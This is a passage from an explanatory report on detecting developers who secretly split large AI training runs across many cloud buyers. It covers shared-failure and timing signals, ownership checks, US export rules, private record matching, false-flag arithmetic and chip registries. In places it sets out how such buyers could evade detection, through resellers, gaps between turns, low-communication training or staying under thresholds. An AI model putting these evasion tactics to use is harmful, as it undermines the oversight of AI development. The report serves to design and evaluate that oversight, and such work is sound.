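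|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals start or end together | Likely | Likely, but not necessary | No | A new data centre opens |
| Same number and type of chips | Likely | Not necessary | Likely | Standard cluster sizes |
| One job begins as another ends | No | No | Likely | The provider rents out the freed chips |
| Jobs stop and restart together | Yes | Rarely | No | A shared power, network or storage fault |

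These expectations follow from how each kind of training works. Nobody appears to have tested the signals on AI customers.

Simultaneous starts are probably the weakest signal. If a provider's 200 large customers each started one rental on a random day of the year, about 55 pairs would start on the same day by chance. Real starts cluster more, since many customers may be waiting for the same new machines. Ten reservations that all begin and end on the same days would be more unusual, especially if the customers had asked for those dates before the provider offered them.

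The size of a job helps link accounts only if it is unusual. Two accounts that each use exactly 363 servers are more likely to be linked than two that each use 2,048 chips, because engineers often build clusters in powers of two. Matching step lengths or model layouts would add some evidence of a link, though unrelated companies that follow the same published recipe could share those too.

Researchers could use the public job records from Google and the MIT Supercloud to estimate how often these coincidences happen among unrelated users, but Seferis and Fist warn that the records don't represent frontier training. Jobs that each use a few chips are a poor guide to customers who reserve thousands for months. A cloud provider could count the coincidences in its own contracts, and would need to do so before treating any of them as suspicious.

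For buyers who take turns, the hand-off is more informative than the dates. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights and everything else the training software needs to resume. When one buyer's turn ends, the next buyer has to load that checkpoint. In the example, the checkpoint is about 12 terabytes, and the run needs nine such transfers.

Jobs routinely load checkpoints when they restart after a failure, and many customers begin by downloading a public model to fine-tune. But a customer's first job normally has no earlier checkpoint of its own. File size may also help distinguish a public model from a checkpoint saved during training, because a public model usually consists of weights alone, about 2 terabytes for a trillion parameters. The provider can estimate the model's size from the traffic within the job and compare it with the file. If a new customer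 begins by loading a file six times larger than the weights, the job is probably continuing somebody's training run.

The provider could then check whether another customer had recently saved a file of that size and stopped training. Cloud storage records would show this most clearly if both accounts used the same provider. An innocent customer might have moved an unfinished project from another cloud company or taken one over from a business partner, so the provider would have to ask the customer.

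Longer gaps between turns would make the dates harder to match, but they would also delay the model. A week's gap at each of the nine hand-offs would lengthen the example run from 100 days to 163. The buyers would not need to pay for chips during the gaps if they could get 29,000 of them again when the next turn starts.

### Failures that stop every buyer at once

In a synchronous run, a broken chip in one buyer's cluster forces every buyer to wait or restart from the last checkpoint. Such failures are frequent at large scale. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours.

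At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 2,900 H100s would have about 1.4 interruptions a day, and the full run on 29,000 chips would have about 14. If the ten buyers shared that run, each buyer's job would stop about 14 times a day, ten times as often as faults in its own machines would cause. A provider could notice this in one account without comparing it with others.

The comparison between accounts could be even stronger. Two unrelated clusters of this size would each stop about 137 times in 100 days. If the stops were random, they would fall within a minute of each other 0.26 times on average, while two buyers in the shared run would stop together nearly 1,400 times.

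These numbers apply only to clusters that fail as often as Meta's did in 2024. A newer or better-maintained cluster may fail less often, and a badly installed one may fail much more often. Assuming that jobs stop at random times is also unreliable when customers share equipment, because a power cut or faulty storage system can stop many unrelated jobs at once. The provider can allow for this because it knows which equipment failed. It should look for cases where one buyer's server breaks and a second buyer's job stops even though all of the second buyer's machines are healthy.

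The provider can see a job stop more easily if it runs the scheduler itself. Customers who rent whole servers often manage their own jobs, so the provider's log may show only one continuous 100-day reservation. The provider would then have to infer each stop from a fall in power or network traffic, though a record of server faults would still show the cause.

Low-communication training removes much of the evidence from shared stops, since methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo let the other groups keep training when one fails. Buyers who take turns don't share failures either, because only one is training at a time. Shared stops are therefore most useful for detecting synchronous runs, for which the provider also has traffic and power data.

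No published study appears to report how often a provider can correctly link AI customers' accounts, or how often it would mistakenly link unrelated ones. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies probably already look for people who pose as several customers to evade the terms of service, but they give no error rates. Results from card fraud or free-trial abuse would be a poor substitute, because those offenders open many cheap accounts and may reuse a device or payment card, while a buyer of 2,900 chips can afford its own office, bank account and lawyer.

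A provider could make a first estimate from customers whose connections it already knows. It could hide the names of parent companies, try to match their subsidiaries from timing and traffic alone, and count the mistakes. This would probably overstate the detection rate, because subsidiaries have no reason to hide their relationship, and many train separate models. Joint projects that customers have declared would be a better test, though there may be few of them.

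### Finding the owner

Egan and Heim propose know-your-customer checks in which providers would collect a company's name and registration, along with the identities of its directors, senior managers and beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is a person who owns at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would verify these details against government registers and ask what the compute was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it.

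If the developer's founder owned all ten buyers, accurate ownership records would reveal the connection. The ownership test is less useful when no one owns a quarter of a company, and it misses a developer who owns no part of the buyers and pays them under contract. In that case, the provider would have to show that the developer exercised substantial control over the buyers, which might depend on agreements that the developer and the buyers keep private.

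The source of the money may be a better clue. Egan and Heim list unclear funding as a possible sign of high risk, and suggest that such a customer might have to clarify the source or lose access to compute. Each of the ten buyers needs millions of dollars, and a new company with no product would struggle to explain where it got the money. Ten buyers with the same investor would be worth comparing, although venture capital firms routinely invest in several AI companies.

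Resellers make developers harder to identify, because the cloud provider may know the reseller's name but not its clients' names. A developer that used ten resellers would appear in none of the provider's contracts. Resellers can also cause false alarms. If a provider ran Seferis and Fist's second algorithm on a reseller's whole account, the algorithm would add together consecutive jobs from unrelated clients.

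The timing of the check also matters. Egan and Heim wanted full checks only for customers who used about as much compute as training models like GPT-4 took, with warnings at 50% and 80% of that threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Each of the ten buyers performs 1.02 × 10^25 operations, or 49% of that, so none would set off the first warning. If the provider instead counted every chip-hour at full speed, each buyer would pass the first warning after 42 days and the threshold after 84. If the contract fixed the number of chips and days in advance, the provider could calculate this total before the job began.

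Egan and Heim expected most customers to use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. If they were right, several customers who stopped just below it would deserve attention. Their 2023 forecast may no longer hold, since training runs have grown and more companies can afford 10^25 FLOP.

### What the law requires of cloud providers

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed making such checks compulsory for foreign customers. Its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would have required American cloud providers to collect names, addresses, payment sources and the IP addresses that customers used to log in. It used the same 25% ownership test as Egan and Heim. Providers would also have had to make sure foreign resellers ran equivalent checks, and to keep the records for at least two years after an account closed.

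The proposal left a large gap for covert aggregation within the United States, because its requirements didn't apply to an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. Ten American companies acting for an American developer would have had to show little more than their nationality.

A separate part covered large training runs by foreign customers. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, explain that providers would have reported the expected compute, the start and end dates, and details of the model and its security. The dates would have helped match buyers to one another. But much of the information would have come from customers, and Allison and Triolo doubted it would be easy to verify.

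CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, advised the department in its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* to proceed with only the identity checks for now. Companies objected to the proposal's cost, and some warned that honest AI developers would move to foreign providers, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*.

The department doesn't appear to have adopted the 2024 proposal. The part on training runs was based on Executive Order 14110, which ended in January 2025. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but it changes the export regulations, not the part of the code the proposal would have amended.

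The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), aims to stop companies based in China and certain other countries from renting restricted American chips in overseas data centres. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide such a company with more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value. The limit is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s.

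The rule addresses some forms of splitting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, and it covers access through intermediaries. If 260 buyers with 112 chips each were all working for one Chinese company, dividing the chips among them would not make the run lawful, but someone would still have to discover that the buyers were linked.

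Suppliers and data centres must do most of that work. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers have direct or indirect owners in the restricted countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a data centre's refusal or inability to answer counts as a warning sign. Unless the supplier resolves it, the government will presume that the supplier knew it needed a licence. Data centres that already provide more than the permitted amount have 90 days to get a licence.

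This is a much stronger incentive to check identities than the unfinished 2024 proposal, but its purpose is narrower. The checks screen for Chinese and other restricted owners, so ten buyers acting for a developer in California could all pass. The limit also applies to access to computing capacity, not to the amount of compute that went into a particular model.

The rule's legal basis may be open to dispute. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity wasn't an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The House passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November (NDTV Profit, *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*).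 At the start of December, lawmakers were trying to use the annual defence bill to impose other chip restrictions, including a permanent ban on Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Judging by banking, a legal duty may achieve little without enforcement. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators didn't enforce the rules on reporting large cash transactions, and Egan and Heim note that few banks complied. After the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, reports increased sharply, but customers also tried harder to avoid being reported. Compliance can also be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that it cost American financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022. They expect a scheme for AI compute to cost far less because it would cover only a few providers and customers. A threshold low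 enough to catch 40 or 260 buyers would make that less likely.

### Comparing records between providers

If each buyer uses a different cloud company, the records are split between those companies, even if their identity checks are perfect. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that providers will struggle to detect parallel structuring without sharing information, and that work on customer checks is progressing too slowly. Seferis and Fist assume that providers will report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of legal names. They acknowledge that this happens only partly today and think the main obstacles are political, since the United States, Europe and China would have to cooperate.

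The central body would need a common identifier for each beneficial owner, perhaps based on a passport or tax number. If each provider assigned its own customer number, the numbers would never match. A number for each company would match only if that company rented from more than one provider, so it would not link the ten buyers, which are different companies.

Providers could compare such identifiers without showing each other their customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest a method called private set intersection. In one common version, each provider converts an owner's identifier into a number x by the same public formula. The first provider raises x to a secret power a, the second raises the result to its own secret power b, and both calculations keep only the remainder after division by a large prime number. They repeat the process in the opposite order for the second provider's list. Because

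(x^a)^b = (x^b)^a,

an owner on both lists produces the same final number. The providers learn which entries match, while the others remain unreadable.

This works only for exact matches. A different spelling or a second passport can produce a completely different number, so providers would have to verify identifiers before comparing them. The method can't find a client whose name isn't on either list. A match proves only that someone has an interest in two customers, who may be training separate models.

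Comparing schedules privately is harder, because similar dates matter as well as identical ones. Providers could round the start and end of each rental to the nearest day and the number of chips to the nearest hundred, then compare the rounded figures. To match failures across accounts, they would need times accurate to about a minute, which would reveal much more about each customer's work. A central body could request those detailed records only after a shared owner, a shared investor or similar schedules had linked two accounts.

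Competition law is another obstacle in the United States, because large cloud companies would be exchanging information about their customers. Egan and Heim point to a government statement that well-designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They recommend official guidance or, if necessary, a law to protect a similar scheme for compute. The 2024 proposal would have restricted access to customer records but allowed providers to share threat information with one another. It is unclear whether an undisclosed training run would count as a threat, because the proposal concerned malicious cyber activity.

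Privacy objections would remain even if the antitrust problem were solved. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the view that customer checks for cloud computing are incompatible with existing privacy rules. Allison and Triolo write that concern is particularly strong in Europe, where a group of French experts warned that American checks could expose trade secrets and strengthen American companies. Their alternative is for developers to report to their own governments, which would exchange selected information. Cloud providers would confirm that a report existed without sending the details abroad.

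That arrangement would reduce the flow of sensitive data, but it relies on the developer to name all the buyers. To detect covert aggregation, each provider would also have to send its government the chip-hours, rental dates and beneficial owners of customers who reported nothing unusual. Each of the ten buyers could truthfully report a run of 10^25 FLOP, and only comparing the reports could show that they described parts of the same model.

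## Turning signals into a decision to investigate

Comparing every customer's records will produce a long list of suspects, most of them innocent. This happens even with an accurate test, because customers who are secretly aggregating compute are likely to be rare.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose customers declare that 10,000 jobs are not training, but 20 of them are. The provider checks all the jobs with Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which is based on chip counters. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work.

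| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly training | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Honestly declared | 305 | 9,675 | 9,980 |

The classifier labels 97% of the jobs correctly, yet only 20 of its 325 flags (6%) are correct. Honest jobs outnumber hidden ones by 499 to 1, so a small error rate among honest jobs produces far more incorrect flags than there are hidden jobs.

The classifier gives each job a probability of being training, and the provider flags jobs above a threshold. With a higher threshold, the provider wrongly flags fewer honest jobs but misses more hidden training. If a high threshold detected 80% of 20 hidden training jobs and wrongly flagged 0.1% of 10,000 honest jobs (assumed figures), there would be 16 correct flags and 10 false ones. It matters who chooses the threshold, since Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to prefer a low one and a cloud company to prefer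 a high one to avoid bothering paying customers.

### From half a minute to a whole job

The published rates apply to 30-second windows, so the table treats each job as if the provider had checked only one window. Rahman and Tajdari tested 26,496 overlapping windows from 1,396 runs, or about 19 windows per run. A real job may last for months, and the error rate for the whole job depends on how the provider combines the results from its windows.

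Flagging a job after a single suspicious window would produce too many false flags to be useful. If errors were random, half of all honest jobs would be falsely flagged within 12 minutes, and each would get about 88 false flags a day. Requiring half of the day's windows to look like training would remove almost all of these false flags.

But the errors may not be random. A rate of 3.06% could mean that the classifier misreads the same 3% of honest jobs every time, rather than occasionally misreading any job. If so, the provider would still have about 305 false flags after a day of monitoring. Kimpson's tests suggest that some errors persist, since one version of a rebuilt classifier labelled every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. Rahman and Tajdari also acknowledge that they didn't test chatbots serving many users at once, data-processing pipelines or predictive analytics, all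 of which are common on commercial clouds.

Kimpson and colleagues show one way to accumulate evidence in their day-long test of the power tracker. They compare each five-minute window with 5,000 simulated windows from innocent buildings. If a fraction p of the innocent windows score at least as high, the new window gets a value of

e = 1 / (2√p).

A window in the top 1% has a value of 5, while one in the middle has a value of about 0.7. The detector multiplies the values together as the windows arrive and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Innocent windows average a value of 1, so even a long run of them rarely pushes the product past 1,000. In 2,000 simulated innocent days, the detector raised three false alarms.

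This rule lets the verifier stop at any time without increasing the false-alarm rate. The guarantee depends on the comparison windows, though. If a real building has a rhythm that none of the simulated ones had, its windows will keep scoring high and the product will keep growing. Kimpson and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating on the building's own records from periods without training.

### Half a million pairs

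All of these flags concern whether a job is training. Linking buyers is harder, because the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of accounts. Among 1,000 accounts there are

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs.

A test that wrongly matched 0.1% of unrelated pairs would produce about 500 false links. The ten buyers in the example form 45 pairs, so even if the test found all 45, about 92% of the links would be wrong. With 10,000 accounts pooled from several providers, there would be about 50,000 false links.

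False links do more harm if the provider merges linked accounts into groups, as Jiang and colleagues' system does with chips. With 500 random false links, about 63% of the accounts would have at least one. Chains of these links could make dozens of unrelated customers look like one training run.

Requiring every account in a group to match every other would greatly reduce the number of accidental groups. If false matches were independent, the expected number of accidental trios would be only 0.17, and groups of four would almost never occur. However, real coincidences tend to cluster, because customers in the same building share faults and may have copied the same published design. The rule also suits shared rhythms better than traffic records. Ten buyers in a synchronous run share one rhythm, so all 45 pairs should match. If they exchange updates in a ring, each sends data to only one neighbour,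 so traffic records link only ten of those pairs.

Sorting jobs before comparing them is more dependable. If the provider first excludes everyone who isn't training on a large cluster and has 200 accounts left, there are 19,900 pairs and about 20 false links, fewer than the 45 true ones.

### Combining several signals

A single signal is seldom enough, but several together can be convincing. The usual way to combine them is with a likelihood ratio, which compares how often a signal appears in the two cases:

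likelihood ratio = P(signal, if the accounts share a run) / P(signal, if they are unrelated).

The provider starts with the odds that a random pair of accounts shares a run and multiplies them by the ratio for each signal. For the ten buyers among 1,000 accounts, the starting odds are 45 to 499,455, or about 1 to 11,100.

Every probability in the second and third columns of this example is an assumption, chosen to show the arithmetic. Nobody has published measured values.

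| Signal found for a pair | Assumed chance if they share a run | Assumed chance if unrelated | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a shared run so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals start and end on the same days | 60% | 2% | 30 | 0.3% |
| Large, regular traffic between the accounts | 70% | 0.1% | 700 | 65% |
| Jobs repeatedly stop together | 80% | 1% | 80 | 99.3% |

The traffic signal alone would bring the probability to only about 6%, despite its high ratio. If the provider instead looked for traffic and found none, the ratio would be 30% divided by 99.9%, or about 0.3, which would make a shared run less likely but not rule it out.

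The starting odds are the least certain number, since nobody knows how many hidden runs exist. If only one in ten clouds like this one had a hidden run, the final probability would fall from 99.3% to about 94%. A provider could use its own contracts to estimate the chances for unrelated accounts, but it knows of few shared runs it could use to estimate the chances for accounts that are working together.

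### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent given whether the accounts share a run. Power, traffic and scheduling records from one job often don't meet this condition. Chips draw less power while they exchange updates, so bursts of traffic coincide with dips in power. If two accounts have matching rhythms in their power draw, their traffic will probably match too, whether or not they share a run.

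Faults make the problem worse. Suppose a storage system fails and stops two unrelated jobs. The scheduler logs two stops, the power meters register two drops and the switches record two gaps in traffic. A provider that treated these as three separate signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 80, would multiply its odds by 512,000 and conclude with 98% probability that the accounts shared a run. Counting the event once would raise the probability to only 0.7%.

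The ratio for a second signal should be calculated only from cases that already show the first. The provider should check how many unrelated pairs whose jobs stopped together also had matching drops in power. If nearly all of them did, the power reading adds almost nothing. Two instruments can overlap considerably. On their desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari found that the chip's own power reading and the reading at the wall socket had a correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect proportion.

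Several tests can also miss the same hidden run for the same reason. Low-communication training, for example, weakens the traffic signal, the shared stops and the common rhythm all at once. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a developer watched at the level of the chip, the cluster and the building has to evade detection at every layer at once, and that the difficulty adds up. This is true when each layer needs its own disguise. Three tests that each miss 20% of hidden runs would all miss the same run only 0.8% of the time if they were independent, but could do so 20% of the time if one change in the training method defeated all three.

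Ownership and payment records are more useful as a second check because they don't depend on how the chips behave. A storage fault that changes chip activity, for example, won't affect records showing whether two companies share an investor.

### From a flag to an inspection

A 6% chance of hidden training is a good reason to send a customer a question but a poor reason to send inspectors. It makes sense to start with cheap, mild checks and keep the intrusive ones for the few cases that remain. The table below continues the example of 10,000 jobs, assuming that the query, the record comparison and the closer measurement each clear 80% of the innocent customers who reach them and wrongly clear 5% of the hidden runs.

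| Stage | Innocent jobs that reach it | Hidden runs that reach it | Cost to an innocent customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | 9,980 | 20 | Routine monitoring |
| Customer query | 305 | 20 | Staff time, some disclosure of plans |
| Record comparison | 61 | 19 | Owners, dates and payments shown to outsiders |
| Closer measurement | 12 | 18 | Interrupted work, exposure of technical methods |
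| Inspection | 2 | 17 | Delay, outsiders near code and data |

By the last stage, most of the remaining cases are real, although no single check was very accurate. The actual figures would be worse if the same unusual jobs caused errors in every check.

The provider should ask the customer for something it can verify, such as the size of the model or the source of its starting weights. It needs to save its detailed logs before sending the query, because a guilty customer may change its behaviour after reading it. For an honest company, the main burden is explaining an unannounced product to a supplier that may also be a competitor. Some companies may have to answer such questions anyway. If the Remote Access Security Act passed and regulators used its powers, cloud providers would have to verify both buyers and end users (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

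Finding the partners of one flagged account means searching the records of the other 999 accounts, including those of people who were never under suspicion. Seferis and Fist assume anonymised reports, which would limit this exposure until the regulator found a match. Egan and Heim would have providers report high-risk customers to the government. The government, rather than the company, would then decide whether to investigate, but an innocent customer could be left with an official record.

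Closer measurement can disrupt a large customer's work. Opening one server to fit a current probe may stop a whole synchronous job, and for one of the ten buyers a one-hour stop wastes 2,900 chip-hours. Inspectors could wait for a scheduled repair, or ask the customer to swap in a spare server first.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches may also restrict this stage. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, discusses whether courts would treat a cloud company as a government agent if it had no purpose of its own for monitoring customers' data. On that reasoning, a provider that records traffic to diagnose slow jobs is less likely to be treated as a government agent than one that installs a probe only because a regulator asked. The article also discusses whether encryption and contractual promises strengthen a customer's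 claim to privacy, and whether sharing information with another company weakens it.

An inspection might involve interviewing staff, examining training records and re-running part of the job. Suspending the job in the meantime would be a severe penalty for an innocent customer. One buyer with 2,900 chips would lose about 490,000 chip-hours in a week's suspension. Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites together, since asynchronous training can continue without one of them.

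The provider should also check a few randomly chosen jobs that weren't flagged, because investigating flagged jobs shows how many flags were false but not how many hidden runs the detector missed.

### How likely detection must be to deter

The chance of being caught matters to a developer only in combination with the penalty. Suppose hiding a run is worth G dollars to a developer. If the authorities discover it, the developer loses that benefit and pays a fine F. Hiding stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery is greater than

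G / (G + F).

Rahman gives the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 as $1 million. If avoiding the rules were worth $20 million (an assumed figure), the authorities would have to catch more than 95% of hidden runs to deter the developer. With a fine of $100 million, catching 17% would be enough. This calculation leaves out damage to reputation, which may matter more to a large company than the fine.

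A larger fine lets a regulator manage with weaker detection, but it makes a mistaken finding more harmful. It may also discourage companies or countries from joining a voluntary scheme. Reducing false accusations would avoid both problems, which is a reason to spend money on the middle stages of an investigation as well as on better sensors.

### Where there is no telemetry

Nobody can combine signals from a site they don't know exists. Rahman rates six countermeasures for developers who own many small sites. The ratings are qualitative judgements, and "burden" means the burden on people who aren't doing distributed training.

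| Countermeasure | Effect against companies and other non-state groups | Effect against states | Burden | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
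| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and distributed training lets many sites work together on one training run. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips at declared sites and installing cameras to make sure that none leave.

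Remote location checks would need less access. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. The signal must travel both ways and can't exceed the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting its secret key. Rahman adds that current chips lack this mechanism and that it can't be added to many of them later. A developer could therefore supplement registered chips with older ones that nobody tracks.

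A registry also would not show that ten renters are working together, because the chips they rent belong to a cloud company and are exactly where the registry lists them. It would help only if it recorded who was using the chips, and the regulator would still have to link those users to one another.

Rahman also suggests a chip mechanism that allows high-speed links only within an approved group, and says it would directly block the communication that low-communication training needs. This claim seems too strong, because the sites in Rahman's model exchange updates over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second. To block those exchanges, the mechanism would have to restrict slow connections as well.

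Registering clusters by memory would close a gap in the proposed treaty, which counts only speed. Fifty older A100 chips are slightly slower than the treaty's limit of 16 H100s but have more than three times the memory, so each site can hold a larger model. Rahman proposes a limit of 1,280 gigabytes and estimates that it would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 FLOP run by about 50%. The burden may be greater than the table suggests. Rahman expects the rule to affect only clusters with at least 4,000 gigabytes, usually 17 or more specialised chips, but nine of the GH200 chips in Rahman's list, at 144 gigabytes each, would exceed the 1,280-gigabyte limit.

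Whistleblowers become more likely as an operation grows. If each person who knew about a hidden run had a 1% chance of reporting it (an assumed figure), the chance of at least one report would be 63% with 100 people and 95% with 300. Rahman argues that hundreds of scattered sites need a large workforce for purchasing, installation and repairs. Ten buyers who rent from cloud companies need far fewer people, because the providers' technicians maintain the machines without knowing what they are for. If only ten people knew the plan, the chance of at least one report would be about 10%. Rahman's "high" rating therefore may not apply to rented compute.

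The size of the reward also matters. Rahman's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. Under SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, an informant would receive at most $300,000, which might not compensate a well-paid engineer for risking their career. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Rahman reports has passed the Senate, would create similar rewards for reporting breaches of chip export rules. Rewards for reporting undisclosed training runs would need a separate programme.

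Financial investigators would look for the hardware purchases. Rahman estimates that matching the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B with small hidden sites would take $441 million of hardware, and considers private purchases of that size easy to detect. This is less convincing for the $1.6 million of hardware needed to pass 10^24 FLOP, because many ordinary companies could spend that much on computers. Ten renters don't buy hardware, so investigators would have to trace the rental payments to their source.

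Rahman argues that physical access to even one suspected site can expose the wider operation. Inspectors might, for example, find the addresses that the machines there exchange updates with. Rahman cites as a precedent the nuclear inspections between the United States and Russia, under a treaty that allowed up to 18 a year. Those inspectors worked from an agreed list of sites, whereas an AI inspector would first have to learn that a hidden site existed.

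*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concedes that the treaty proposal did not adequately address one kind of threat, and combines whistleblowers and inspections with an early effort to gather chips into fewer places. Rahman, Scher and Thiergart also did their work at MIRI, so their agreement on tracking chips is closer to one opinion than to three independent ones.
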